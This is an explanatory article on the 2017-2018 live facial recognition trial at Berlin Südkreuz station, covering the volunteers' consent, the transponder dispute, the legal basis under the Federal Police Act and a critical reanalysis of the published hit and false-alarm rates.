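# Digitalcourage and the facial recognition trial at Berlin Südkreuz station

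## How the trial at Südkreuz worked

From 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, the German federal police tested live facial recognition at Berlin Südkreuz, a large railway station south of the city centre. The software compared the faces in a running camera feed with stored faces and raised an alarm on a match. The stored faces belonged to volunteers, but the cameras filmed everybody who walked through the test areas. Digitalcourage, a German association for privacy and digital rights, opposed the trial along with several allied groups. They disputed the volunteers' consent, objected to the scanning of passers-by, and later challenged the accuracy figures that the Interior Ministry published.

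The Interior Ministry commissioned the headquarters of the federal police, the force responsible for railway stations, airports and borders, to run the trial. Headquarters had its Berlin directorate carry out the practical work, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt) advised. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway company, signed a contract that let the police use the station, but it took no part in the facial recognition test. The government set out these roles in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (2017), a parliamentary paper containing its replies to written questions from the Greens. Deutsche Bahn was a partner only in the wider "security station" project, and it led the other half of that project, a later test of software for spotting dangerous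 situations.

### What the ministry wanted

Thomas de Maizière, interior minister when the trial began, presented it as a way to catch terrorists. He said in June 2017 that the police already had video surveillance in stations but could not load a fugitive terrorist's picture into software that would alert them. If the test went well, he wanted to use the technology in other places and in a range of criminal investigations, according to the news report *Germany to test face recognition software in terror fight* (2017). He also expected the public to feel safer and the police to deter and solve more crimes, according to *Facial recognition pilot begins at Berlin train station* in the trade publication Biometric Update. On launch day, the Associated Press quoted him in *Germany tests facial recognition technology at rail station* (2017) as saying that "technical progress must not stop at our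 security services."

The government did not name a hit rate that the software had to reach. When the Greens asked what would count as success, the government replied in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of August 2017 that the ministry would look for significant added value for the work of the federal police. That left the ministry a good deal of room to judge the outcome afterwards.

Before Südkreuz, the Bundeskriminalamt (federal criminal police) had tested facial recognition at Mainz main station. The test, called "Foto-Fahndung" (photo search), ran from October 2006 to the end of January 2007, with 200 commuters standing in for wanted people. The Bundeskriminalamt concluded that software can pick wanted people out of a crowd only when the external conditions, especially the lighting, are right. The project summary published by the European Crime Prevention Network, *Biometric face recognition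 as a police search tool*, puts the achievable recognition rate at over 60 percent with a false acceptance rate of 0.1 percent. At Mainz, that false acceptance rate would have meant about 23 people a day facing further police measures if no officer had checked the matches first. In *Tests als Medien der Gewöhnung*, the media scholars Schabacher and Spallinger (2023) treat Südkreuz as the successor to this failure and think that Mainz put the new trial under some pressure to succeed.

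### From camera image to alarm

The software first searches each image from a surveillance camera for faces. This step, detection, establishes only that a face is present. *Imminent dystopia* (Eireiner, 2020), a study of the German press coverage of the trial, distinguishes it from recognition, the attempt to match the face against a database. If the software finds no face, because someone is looking down at a phone or has the light behind them, it can't go on to recognise the person.

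After finding a face, the software converts it into a template, a set of numbers it can compare with others. Eireiner describes two broad methods, one that measures landmarks such as the eyes, nose and jaw in relation to each other and one that computes a characteristic value from the whole face. The federal police could not inspect the algorithms used at Südkreuz because the makers treated them as trade secrets. The government conceded this after the trial in its replies to the Left party, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018).

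The software then compared each face with templates it had computed from the volunteers' pictures, which the police had already loaded into a reference database. Berlin's data protection commissioner (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) defined the technique in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017) as using sensors to measure the biological features of a face and a computer to compare the result with the templates in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. Two pictures of the same person almost never yield the same numbers, because the light, angle and expression differ, so somebody has to set a similarity threshold, the score above which the software reports a match.

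If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 70, a volunteer who glances sideways and scores 74 still sets off an alarm, but so does a stranger who resembles a volunteer and scores 72. At a threshold of 80, the stranger no longer sets off an alarm, but the software also misses the volunteer. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of passages by people in the reference database that the system recognises) and the false hit rate (the share of all people checked for whom it wrongly reports a match). Better pictures or a better algorithm can move the scores of strangers and real matches further apart, but as long as the two ranges overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. A hit rate therefore means little without the false hit rate at the same threshold.

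A larger reference database also produces more false alarms, because the software compares every passer-by with every stored face. If a comparison between two strangers produces a false match with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the chance that a passer-by sets off a false alarm against *N* stored faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *p* when *p* is small. If *p* were one in 100,000, for illustration, about 0.3 percent of strangers would set off an alarm against 312 faces and about 0.6 percent against 600. To keep the false alarm rate constant as the database grows, the operator has to raise the match threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people on the list.

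A score above the threshold triggers the alarm. In regular use, an officer would then compare the two faces and decide whether to act, and the ministry stressed that the systems were only meant to alert. But the government told the Left party in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of November 2018 that checking false alarms at the monitors was not part of the test, and that a match had no legal consequences for anyone. The trial could therefore measure how often the software was wrong, but not how quickly or reliably officers would notice. Speed matters because a person can get far enough from the cameras within a minute that officers may never find them, EUCPN warned in the Mainz summary.

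### Cameras, software and volunteers

The police used cameras that Deutsche Bahn had already installed. According to Eireiner, one pointed at an entrance, one at an exit and one at an escalator. Blue markings showed where facial recognition was running, and white ones marked a route that avoided it. Schabacher and Spallinger note that the police kept the station's existing lighting to see how well the software worked in real conditions. About 106,000 people passed through the station on an average day, and the test cameras filmed about 26,000 of them.

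*Facial recognition surveillance test extended* (2017) describes three laptops that a reporter for the broadcaster DW saw in a plain room above the western hall. They ran round the clock to process the faces of people coming down the escalator and stairs, on a closed network with no internet connection.

The federal police rented three commercial systems, the most that the station's video installation could support. They approached several companies after a technical preselection instead of holding an open tender. They looked for good results in international studies, experience with very large installations such as airports, or especially innovative algorithms. The software also had to work with the existing cameras. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018), the government named the suppliers as AnyVision, Herta Security (with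 its product BioSurveillance) and OT-Morpho, which changed its name to IDEMIA during the trial.

Eireiner gives a different list, taken from 2017 press reports: Dell, Elbex and L-1 Identity Solutions. The lists could both be correct if these firms held the contracts and supplied software that others had written, but the government's later list is the safer guide to whose software the police tested. Eireiner also writes that each camera fed a different program. This is hard to reconcile with DW's description of three laptops all monitoring the same stairs, or with the federal police's later evaluation, which combined the results of all three systems.

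Any adult who regularly used the station could volunteer. The police did not try to balance the group by age, sex or skin colour, because they reasoned that regular users would be representative of the station's travellers. The police stored each volunteer's name, date and place of birth, phone number and email address along with the pictures. The trial began with 275 volunteers, and 312 took part in the first phase, including eight members of the federal police.

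Each volunteer received a 25-euro Amazon voucher, and those who passed through most often could win prizes, including Apple watches. Nabert (2017), in *Ein schlechtes Experiment*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*, reported that the main prizes would go to the three volunteers with the most recorded passages. The incentive made sense for a test that needed as many passages as possible, but it also gave people a reason to walk past the cameras when they had no train to catch. The police set no rules for how to walk through, and when volunteers asked, told them to behave naturally.

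To know whether the software had missed someone, the police needed a record of who had really been there, independent of the cameras. For this the volunteers carried a transponder, a small Bluetooth device. Receivers from the firm Roth ITK registered it in the recognition area, and the police could then set that record beside the alarms:

- If the transponder registered and the software named the right volunteer, that was a hit.
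- If the transponder registered and no alarm followed, the software had missed someone.
- If an alarm came without a transponder, the police had to look at the images. The software might have mistaken a stranger for a volunteer, or a volunteer might have left the device at home.

The government maintained that the reference system logged only the time when a volunteer crossed the area. A separate dispute arose over what else the device could record.

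### Two phases

The trial was originally planned to last six months. In that first phase, the police compared the camera feed with good-quality portraits that were taken for the trial and met biometric standards. The Associated Press reported in *Germany extends facial recognition test at rail station* (2017) that de Maizière visited the station on 15 December 2017 and extended the trial, which he said had gone well so far.

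The second phase addressed a weakness of the first. Police looking for a suspect often have no passport-style portrait, only a poorly lit surveillance camera frame with the head turned. The federal police already used such frames in public appeals for information. For the second six months, they therefore filled the reference database with several images of each volunteer from Südkreuz's own surveillance cameras. The Left party asked whether the police had deliberately made the pictures worse. The government answered in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of August 2018 that they had not, and that the lower quality came from the way the cameras had captured the images.

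| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2017 to January 2018 | February to July 2018 |
| Reference images | Good-quality portraits | Several surveillance images per person |
| Volunteers | 312 | 201 |
| Transponder records | about 41,000 | about 18,000 |
| Rent for the three systems | €74,256 | €29,702 |
| Transponder system, with repairs | €67,887 | €4,915 |
| Floor markings | €39,523 | €32,195 |
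| Vouchers and prizes | €8,040 | €4,950 |

The year-long trial cost about 261,000 euros, not counting staff. In the second phase, the police spent more on floor markings than on renting the software.

De Maizière left office before the results were published. By then he was planning to introduce the technology nationwide, according to the introduction to an interview about the trial by FIfF (2018), a German association of computer professionals. Horst Seehofer, who succeeded him in March 2018, had at that point said nothing about it. Seehofer's ministry published the federal police's final report on 11 October 2018. In the accompanying press release, the head of the force, Dieter Romann, said that the technology would make it easier to recognise and arrest offenders without extra police checks. Four days later, *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), by the campaign group Endstation, said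 that Seehofer, like his predecessor, was suggesting a broad introduction. Endstation opposed the trial, so it is not a neutral source on his intentions, but its interpretation is consistent with the press release. The government as a whole was more cautious, and told the Left party at the end of November that it had not yet decided whether to use the technology regularly.

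## Consent of volunteers and passers-by

Each volunteer signed a declaration of consent, but the test cameras also filmed passers-by who had not signed one. Critics argued that the volunteers had not known what they were agreeing to, a complaint that a better information sheet could have addressed. The police needed a law that allowed them to scan the passers-by, and critics argued that they had none.

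### What the volunteers signed

The government printed the consent form in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of August 2017, after the Greens asked for its wording. Volunteers who signed it agreed that the police would keep their photograph and personal details in a test database for the length of the project. They acknowledged that this included biometric data and that they had no legal duty to provide it. They could withdraw at any time without giving reasons, and the police would then delete or anonymise their data. The form does not mention a transponder, although the Greens had asked specifically how volunteers consented to radio tracking.

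According to the government, recruiters also explained the whole procedure to the volunteers in person, and a sheet of notes listed people they could contact with questions. The volunteers must have known that they were carrying a device, but the government did not describe what the recruiters had told them about it.

The Greens also asked whether people might need to know how the products worked for their consent to be valid. The government answered only that the declaration met the legal requirements. It relied on sections 4 and 4a of the Federal Data Protection Act then in force, which required consent to be freely given and required whoever collected the data to tell people what it was for.

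### The transponder dispute

The government sent those answers on 16 August 2017. Five days later, Digitalcourage announced that the transponder "collects far more data than the federal police reported" to the volunteers, as quoted in The Local's *Facial recognition cameras at Berlin station are tricking volunteers, activists claim*. The devices were iBeacons, battery-powered Bluetooth transmitters that can send an identification number up to 20 metres and record acceleration, temperature and inclination. Digitalcourage argued that this information could be used to draw conclusions about the volunteers outside the test area, and that they had never agreed to this.

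The Greens had assumed in their questions that the volunteers carried RFID chips, which scanners read at the station entrances, and the government had not corrected them. The difference matters for privacy because a beacon transmits all the time, wherever its carrier goes, and anyone with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. A passive RFID chip has no battery and responds only when a nearby reader powers it.

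A ministry spokeswoman rejected the accusation the next day. She conceded that the technology could collect more data than the test required, but said that the project did not use these functions and that they were switched off.

When de Maizière visited the station on 24 August, a member of the project staff told him in the control room that the transponder transmitted only the ambient temperature, battery status and signal strength, according to DW's *Facial recognition divides German public* (2017). Temperature was on Digitalcourage's list of measurements, so at least that sensor seems to have been working two days after the ministry's denial. Paul Gerstenkorn, a Digitalcourage activist, maintained that the device also recorded angle and acceleration. While the minister took questions from journalists, Gerstenkorn searched for transponders with his smartphone, and the device's name, "blukii",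 appeared ten times on the screen.

This demonstration proved that a stranger could detect volunteers nearby with an ordinary phone. Digitalcourage and the ministry gave conflicting accounts of whether the beacons were sending acceleration data, and the demonstration did not settle the question.

If the police really had disabled every sensor, that would answer Digitalcourage's complaint that they were collecting too much, but not its complaint about what they had told people. The volunteers were still carrying a transmitter with abilities that, if Digitalcourage was right, nobody had explained to them, and most of them had no way to check its settings.

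The identification signal had to stay on because the police used it to register who had passed the cameras. If a beacon kept the same number, someone with a receiver near a volunteer's home or office could have logged when the volunteer came and went. The danger was probably small, since few people would have had a reason to follow one of about 300 volunteers. Still, volunteers could have avoided it by leaving the device at home between trips to the station, but only if they knew it was transmitting.

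The second phase raised a similar problem, which attracted less attention. The form printed in August 2017 describes a photograph taken for the project and does not clearly cover the surveillance frames that the police used from February 2018.

### Voßhoff's objection and the reported interruption

Andrea Voßhoff, the Federal Data Protection Commissioner, whose office supervises federal authorities, including the federal police, had not opposed the trial in advance. In April 2017 the newspaper taz reported that she found the plan acceptable. The ministry, the police and Deutsche Bahn briefed her and her Berlin counterpart, Maja Smoltczyk, and a joint inspection of the station followed. The ministry and the federal police were still in contact with her when the government answered the Greens in August.

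After Digitalcourage's announcement, Voßhoff became more critical. She thought that using an active transmitter instead of a passive chip went too far, DW reported. She also said that the police had not "sufficiently" informed the participants, and called for a temporary halt. Voßhoff had accepted the plan and did not object to the trial in general, so her criticism is better evidence of a failure to inform than anything its declared opponents said. The objections that DW reported concerned the volunteers, and she did not join the campaigners in calling the scanning of passers-by illegal.

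The press coverage doesn't make clear whether the police ever stopped the test. The Local wrote that the experiment "was interrupted" on Monday 21 August, the day of the announcement. But DW reported that it was running on the Thursday, when opponents rode the escalators in masks and wigs, or with newspapers in front of their faces, in view of the control room. DW also described the halt as something Voßhoff was asking for. The government mentioned no break when it gave the test's dates in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of November 2018. The test may have paused for a day or two, but it most likely continued without a break.

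### Could passers-by avoid the cameras?

The blue and white markings on the floor and doors carried the words "Gesichtserkennung" (facial recognition) and "Keine Gesichtserkennung" (no facial recognition). Posters in the station referred people to the federal police website. The government told the Greens that travellers could easily avoid the recognition area.

FIfF, the association of computer professionals, disputed this on the day the trial began. In a press release, *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017), it objected that people who depended on the escalator could not avoid the cameras. It also thought the markings looked like advertising, so some travellers would not notice them.

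Campaigners who protested outside the station that day described the same obstacle. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Protest against the introduction of identificational video surveillance* (2017) reports that one entrance had facial recognition and another did not, but people who chose the unmonitored entrance still came to a monitored escalator and had to take the stairs to avoid recognition. The group added that an escalator suited the test because people stand still on it, which makes recognition easier. The stairs may also have been monitored in some places, since the DW reporter who later saw the laptops described them as processing faces from the stairs as well.

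Avoiding the cameras was probably a minor nuisance for a healthy traveller who had read the signs, but "easily" was wrong for someone with a heavy suitcase or a bad knee. People who overlooked the signs made no choice. The government cited the signs and the alternative route as safeguards, and did not argue that passers-by consented by walking in. Its claim was weaker than an argument from consent, but easier to defend.

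FIfF also pointed out that an alternative route would disappear in regular use. That is surely right, because a wanted person would take it.

### What happened to their faces

The software compared every face it found with the database, but the government treated passers-by as subjects of the station's ordinary video surveillance. The police could keep recordings from that surveillance for up to 30 days. The federal police told DW that they "immediately deleted" the pictures of everyone who was not in the database.

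These statements seem contradictory, but both can be true if the police meant the images inside the recognition software and the government meant the station's normal video archive. The government said its data protection plan for the software had stricter deletion rules than the law required for video. In May 2018, Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Forderungskatalog zum "Projekt Sicherheitsbahnhof Berlin Südkreuz" übergeben* (2018) said that civil society groups had asked about the plan and other parts of the project and received inadequate answers, some of them wrong, or none.

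The police could not delete everyone's images immediately. A police spokesman said at the launch that they would keep images of recognised people for the evaluation, and FIfF inferred that these would include strangers whom the software had mistaken for volunteers. The inference is sound because the police could not count false matches without looking at them.

On 30 March 2017, the conference of federal and state data protection commissioners warned in a resolution that facial recognition could completely destroy people's freedom to move anonymously in public. The Greens cited this resolution in their questions. Voßhoff's office belonged to the conference, but she found the Südkreuz plan acceptable less than three weeks later. The two positions are compatible if the resolution was about widespread use and she approved only a limited trial.

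When the trial started, Maja Smoltczyk, Berlin's Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, warned that facial recognition, unlike ordinary cameras, can identify people, follow them from one camera to the next and link the result with other data about them. The police could use it to pick out people at a demonstration. She added that victims of a leak can't change their faces, so the consequences of identity theft could last a lifetime. She considered the technology lawful only under very narrow conditions, but did not say whether the trial met them.

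### The dispute over section 27

The ministry relied on section 27 of the Federal Police Act for filming and storing the video, and on the volunteers' consent for comparing it with the database. Section 27 lets the federal police use automatic cameras to detect dangers to railway stations, airports and the people in them. The ministry saw no need for a new law, and the government maintained that the design of the test kept the effect on people's rights as small as possible.

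Volunteers could agree to the police storing their templates and searching for them, but they could not consent on behalf of strangers. The software had to measure a stranger's face and compare it with the database before it could establish that the stranger was not in it. In November 2018 the government still wrote that the police had carried out the test exclusively with volunteers who had consented. Yet in the same Deutscher Bundestag paper, it estimated that about 930,000 people were checked during the evaluated periods in the first half-year and 2.01 million in the second. These totals count regular travellers many times, but volunteers account for only a small fraction of them, since their transponders registered about 59,000 times in the entire year.

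The government's best argument was that the software only compared faces and did not identify everyone who walked by. For most people the comparison found no match, so they remained anonymous, unlike people who have to show an identity card.

Endstation, the local alliance against the project, called the test illegal. It cited section 23 of the Federal Police Act and argued that the police had known of no actual danger during the test. That section governs identity checks, so it is a poor fit for a system that did not name most of the people it scanned. Endstation also argued that parliament would first have had to create a solid legal basis. This argument does not depend on section 23, and the wording of section 27 supports it. Section 27 allows the police to use cameras to detect dangers, but the software at Südkreuz was searching for commuters who had volunteered.

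Others objected to the technology more generally. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Videoüberwachung* (2017) called comprehensive "intelligent" video surveillance illegal. Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association, told FIfF that automated facial recognition was a massive intrusion into the right to informational self-determination, which is the right to control the use of one's personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court first recognised this right in its 1983 census decision.

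### From number plates to faces

In December 2018, after the trial had ended, the Constitutional Court ruled on police systems that scan number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. It held that such a check intrudes on the rights of every driver whose plate is scanned, even if there is no match. If the same is true of faces, the ministry can't dismiss comparing faces as ordinary video surveillance merely because there was no match for most passers-by.

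In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, the legal scholar Engel applies the court's decision on number plates to facial recognition. He argues that the legal standards must be even higher for facial recognition because it uses a person's own biometric data, while a number plate relates to a person only indirectly. For number plate checks, the court required a sufficiently concrete and objective reason and a public interest of considerable weight, as well as rules on transparency, legal protection, independent supervision and deletion. Engel finds that section 27 of the Federal Police Act does not address facial recognition and lacks these safeguards. He considers the Act's general rules on data processing too unspecific for permanent facial recognition.

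His conclusion is about permanent use. He writes that in the trial "the monitored individuals had consented beforehand", which is true of the volunteers but false of nearly everyone else the cameras filmed. Because these passers-by had not consented, his objection to section 27 applies to the trial too. The ministry could still reply that a temporary test with warning signs, in which a match had no consequences, was a less serious intrusion than permanent surveillance. That seems fair, but the trial would still lack a legal basis.

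German courts have not always insisted on a specific law, however. After the riots at the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, the city's police used facial recognition to search a large collection of photos and videos for suspects. Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete the database of faces, but the Hamburg Administrative Court ruled the order unlawful. As Engel recounts, the court accepted a broadly worded clause of the Federal Data Protection Act, which permits processing biometric data where it is "absolutely necessary" for a task. It found the software necessary because human reviewers would have needed years to go through the material. Unlike the federal police at Südkreuz, who were testing a product, the Hamburg police were investigating past crimes.

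## What the accuracy figures showed

The federal police reported the software's accuracy as two rates:

hit rate = volunteers' passages that the system recognised ÷ all volunteers' passages

false hit rate = false alarms ÷ all people checked

The false hit rate applies to people who are not on the watchlist, and they are nearly everyone who passes a camera. A rate well below one percent can therefore still mean more false alarms than real ones.

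In their final report the police also combined the three systems. In OR mode an alarm counts if any one system reports a match, so the combination recognises at least as many volunteers as its best member, but it also collects the false alarms of all three. In AND mode all three have to agree. That removes nearly all false alarms, and the combination can never recognise more people than its weakest member. The Left party quoted the main results in its questions to the government, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of November 2018:

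| | Hit rate | False hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, three systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% |
| Second phase, OR mode | over 80% | 0.34% |
| Second phase, AND mode | about two thirds | 0.00018% |

The combination in the first phase must have worked like OR mode, since its hit rate was higher than the average the Left party gave for the single systems. It also fits the interim figures of more than 70 percent recognised and less than 1 percent false positives, which de Maizière published in December 2017 and MPs later quoted in a Bundestag paper.

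### The headline of 80 and 0.1 percent

The Interior Ministry reported a hit rate of 80 percent and a false hit rate of 0.1 percent in its press release of 11 October 2018. Hahn's law dissertation, *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* (2025), quotes the ministry's verdict that the systems had "proved themselves".

None of the combinations in the table produces both headline figures. OR mode reached 80 percent, but with more than three times as many false hits as the headline gives, and AND mode recognised too few people. The headline most likely describes single systems in the second phase. The government told the Left party that the three systems together produced 6,760 false hits in that phase, among about 2.01 million people checked. That is about 2,250 per system, or 0.11 percent, if the total counts each passage once. The systems also missed 567 passages, and the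 police had validated 6,835 transponder records. If the 567 are passages that the three systems combined missed, the combination recognised about 92 percent, which is consistent with a single system recognising just over 80 percent.

Critics interpreted the 80 percent figure differently. Eireiner, citing the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Germany's best-known hackers' association, writes that the individual systems reached only 12 to 65.8 percent in the first phase and that only combining them gave a better result. The Left party gave an average of 68.5 percent for the individual systems in the same phase. An average can't exceed the highest value, so at least one of these figures must be mislabelled.

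The 68.5 percent was probably the best system's average over the first phase, rather than the average of all three. No single system can have done better than the 76.7 percent that the three achieved together, so for them to average 68.5 percent, even the weakest would have needed 52 percent. But the federal police considered only two of the three products suitable for practical police use, which fits a very weak third system better. The 68.5 percent still differs by almost three points from the top of the CCC's range, perhaps because the averages were calculated differently. On either account, no system came close to 80 percent on its own in the first phase, even with good portraits.

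### How much an alarm would be worth

Suppose cameras film 26,000 people a day, as they did at Südkreuz, and ten of them are wanted. In OR mode, with a hit rate of 80 percent, the software would find eight of the ten. It would also raise false alarms for 0.34 percent of the other 25,990, or 88 people. Officers would get 96 alarms a day, and one in twelve would be correct.

In AND mode, the software finds about seven of the ten wanted people and raises 0.05 false alarms a day, or about one every three weeks. On these figures, AND mode is better for everyday use, because the police miss one more wanted person in ten but avoid almost all of the false alarms.

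In general, if *n* people pass, *w* of them are wanted, the hit rate is *h* and the false hit rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are right is

*wh* ÷ (*wh* + (*n* − *w*)*f*)

Ten wanted people a day is a generous assumption for one station. If only one passes per week and the software's error rates stay the same, OR mode produces about 620 false alarms that week and has an 80 percent chance of catching that person. Even AND mode would then produce one false alarm for every two correct ones.

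The AND figure is also based on very little evidence. A rate of 0.00018 percent among 2.01 million people is about four false alarms. The number could be lower, because the government did not explain how it counted people. At 26,000 people a day, 2.01 million would be 77 days of traffic, but seven validated days a month for six months would be only 42. If the total adds up separate headcounts from the three systems, the police checked about 670,000 passages, and the published rate corresponds to a single false alarm. With so few events, the data would also be compatible with a true rate of one false alarm every five to eight days at Südkreuz.

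Even allowing for the tiny sample, the three systems' errors were evidently not independent, presumably because a stranger who closely resembles a volunteer can cause a false match in more than one algorithm. If each system wrongly flagged 0.11 percent of people, independently of the others, all three would agree on a wrong match about once in 700 million passages. The published AND rate is about once in 560,000.

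A real wanted list would probably be longer than the one in the trial, which held 201 volunteers in the second phase. The final report gave the example of the 600 Islamists at large whom the police classed as "Gefährder", people they think capable of a serious attack. With three times as many faces and the same threshold, the 88 false alarms a day in OR mode would rise to about 260.

### The figure of 600 false alarms a day

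Opponents of the technology usually cite a different number, the roughly 600 people a day whom the system would wrongly identify as wanted. The Left party calculated it by applying the first phase's false hit rate of 0.67 percent to the 90,000 people it assumed use Südkreuz every day. Digitalcourage, the CCC, FIfF and two other groups adopted the figure when they jointly called for a ban on facial recognition in January 2020. Their statement, *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (FIfF, 2020), adds that the system wrongly recognised more than one person in 200.

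The multiplication is correct, but the result is a projection for a station with cameras on every route. The test cameras filmed only 26,000 people a day, which at the same rate would mean about 170 false alarms. The critics also used the false alarm rate from the worse of the two phases. At the second phase's rate, 90,000 people a day would set off about 300 false alarms a day in OR mode and one every six days in AND mode. The government put the station's daily traffic at 106,000, so the Left party's estimate was too low.

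AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decision-making, still repeats both numbers in its 2025 article *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*. It writes that the people wrongly suspected "are subjected to unpleasant checks", but nobody was stopped because of a match at Südkreuz. The two numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since one in 200 of 90,000 people is 450, and a rate of 0.67 percent is closer to one in 150.

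According to the Left party, the federal police's own estimate was even higher, at 1,020 false hits a day from a system in OR mode with 15 cameras and 15,000 people a day. Those inputs would produce at most 765 false hits, which is 0.34 percent of the total if each camera sees all 15,000 people. But 1,020 is exactly 0.34 percent of 300,000, the total for 15 cameras that each see 20,000 people, so one of the reported inputs is probably wrong. At 1,020 a day, officers would have a false alarm to check every 85 seconds around the clock.

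### Were the rates reliable?

The CCC called the results unconvincing and "deliberately embellished", and accused the authorities of manipulating them to make them look less disastrous. The Left party put these accusations and many of its own to the government, which answered each one, though often briefly.

Endstation called the combination a conjuring trick to turn three bad recognition systems into one good one. The government replied that an OR combination could be considered in special situations, such as the search for a suspect just before or after a terrorist attack. It said that the extra work for the police could not be quantified in the abstract, and it had no forecast of what three systems would cost compared with one. Running several programs on the same video is a legitimate technique, so "trick" is unfair to the method, but the criticism is stronger when applied to how the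 results were presented. A hit rate from OR mode should be reported with the false hit rate from OR mode. Anyone who reads only the headline could easily believe that the same configuration gives the police 80 percent hits and almost no false alarms.

In the second phase, the combined hit rate rose and the false hit rate halved, although the reference images were worse. The government presented this phase as proof that the software could cope with poor wanted photos. The Left party objected that the reference images came from the same station cameras later used to recognise the volunteers, and asked why the police had not used images from elsewhere. The government answered that Südkreuz had a modern video system like those at several other stations, so the images could just as well have come from one of those stations, and that it saw no effect on the test.

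This reply addresses the type of camera but not its location. An image from Südkreuz shares its angle and lighting with the faces the software has to match, unlike, probably, an image from a petrol station in another city. The police also stored several images of each volunteer. Both changes make recognition easier, and the trial could not separate their effect from that of picture quality. The rates from the second phase are therefore a poor guide to searches with a single frame from an unfamiliar camera.

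In its 2017 press release, issued on the first day of the trial, FIfF predicted that volunteers would be unrealistically cooperative. It argued that earlier tests, including the one at Mainz, had failed mainly because people did not look into the camera, and that prizes for frequent recognition would encourage volunteers to do so. Even volunteers who did not care about the prizes had no reason to hide, while a wanted person can put on sunglasses and a cap or look down at a phone. The government saw no reason to expect different rates in regular use. It had not systematically measured the effect of hats and scarves, but reported that in individual samples they did not fundamentally impair recognition, and that all the systems could in principle recognise faces at unfavourable angles.

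That may be true of travellers merely dressed for winter. FIfF is surely right about people trying to avoid recognition, and Endstation noted that the police had not tested the system on such people. The measured hit rate is best understood as the rate for wanted people who do not know about the cameras or do not care.

The police also checked only part of their data. They usually validated at least seven days a month, going through the alarms from those days and judging which were correct. In the second phase they validated 6,835 of about 18,000 transponder records. Several thousand records are plenty for estimating a hit rate if the chosen days are typical, but the government did not explain how the police chose them.

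The evaluation of the first phase covered only October to January. According to the final report, backlight spoils images especially in summer, so the Left party asked whether the results applied to other seasons. The government replied that the trial had covered every season and all kinds of weather. That was true, but the summer months of the evaluation fell in the second phase, which used different reference images. The police therefore published no evaluation of facial recognition using good portraits in summer light.

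The published false-hit rate for the first phase, 0.67 percent, also doesn't match the raw counts. The government reported 4,397 false hits among about 930,000 people, which is 0.47 percent. For the second phase, 6,760 false hits among 2.01 million people give the published rate of 0.34 percent. A technical fault lost the headcounts for some days in November 2017, but that can't explain the difference, because missing people would make the calculated rate too high. The police may have averaged the daily rates, in which case a quiet day with many false alarms would count as much as a busy day with few. The published rate makes the software look worse than the counts do, which is hard to reconcile with the CCC's accusation that the authorities manipulated the results in the software's favour, at least for this figure.

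### What the police did not measure

The Left party asked how the volunteers broke down by age, sex and skin colour, and whether the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. The government provided no breakdown and no separate error rates, and relied on the volunteers being representative of the station's travellers. But even in a representative group, the software could work badly for a small minority with little effect on the overall rate. False alarms are also hard to assess by group, because they mostly affected passers-by, and the police had no record of how many passers-by belonged to each group. The trial therefore provides no evidence either way on discrimination.

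The government said it knew of no deliberate manipulation by the manufacturers and that outsiders had no access to the closed network. The manufacturers kept their algorithms secret, but errors can be counted without seeing the algorithms. The police could also have broken those errors down by group without the manufacturers' help, but they did not.

The government relied on officers to catch the false alarms. The police assumed in their final report that officers could recognise these immediately by comparing the two pictures, but the trial did not test this. The Left party suspected that the check would become harder as the database grew. The government disagreed because an officer compares only two faces, however many are stored. That is true, but a larger database gives the software more chances to find a close lookalike for each passer-by, so some pairs would be harder to tell apart.

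Officers may not always notice a false match. Hahn reports that American police arrested at least six innocent Black people after false matches. One man was suspected of a theft in a suburb of New Orleans, a place he had never visited, seven hours' drive from his home. The match was the only lead against him. In these cases police were trying to identify unknown suspects, work where investigators have days to look at a picture. Officers at a station would have perhaps a minute, although they could also ask for an identity card.

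Endstation also complained that no independent scientists had accompanied the trial. Independent evaluators could have explained the 0.1 percent figure, which was instead left to the ministry. Before the results came out, Ulrich Schellenberg of the German Bar Association told FIfF that interim reports remained unpublished and that he expected the authorities to present the project as a success whatever the numbers were.

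### Better algorithms and rare targets

Facial recognition has improved since the trial, though laboratory tests can be a poor guide to what this means for a railway station. Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01* (2019) describes a test by an independent laboratory of four commercial systems, using pictures from the Bundeskriminalamt. These systems give investigators a list of candidates, 100 in this test, for experts to examine. A live system has to decide within moments whether to raise an alarm, often from a moving face. Since nearly everyone on a candidate list is the wrong person, a test of such lists does not measure how often a live system would raise a false alarm.

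Even a much more accurate system could raise mostly false alarms, because wanted people are rare. In 2017 FIfF put the error rate under laboratory conditions, with sharp cameras and very good lighting, at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. If a live system at Südkreuz achieved one false alarm per 10,000 people, it would still produce about 18 a week. If one wanted person passed through each week and the system always recognised them, 18 of 19 alarms would point to innocent people. Officers could easily handle that many alarms, so such a system might well be useful.

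The German state of Saxony has tried live facial recognition in regular police work. It allowed its use on public roads near the border from 2019 to the end of 2023, then let the power lapse. According to Hahn, Saxony's interior ministry said that the technology took too much technical work and staff, and that it had not succeeded in practice.

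## From the trial to the Federal Police Act of 2026

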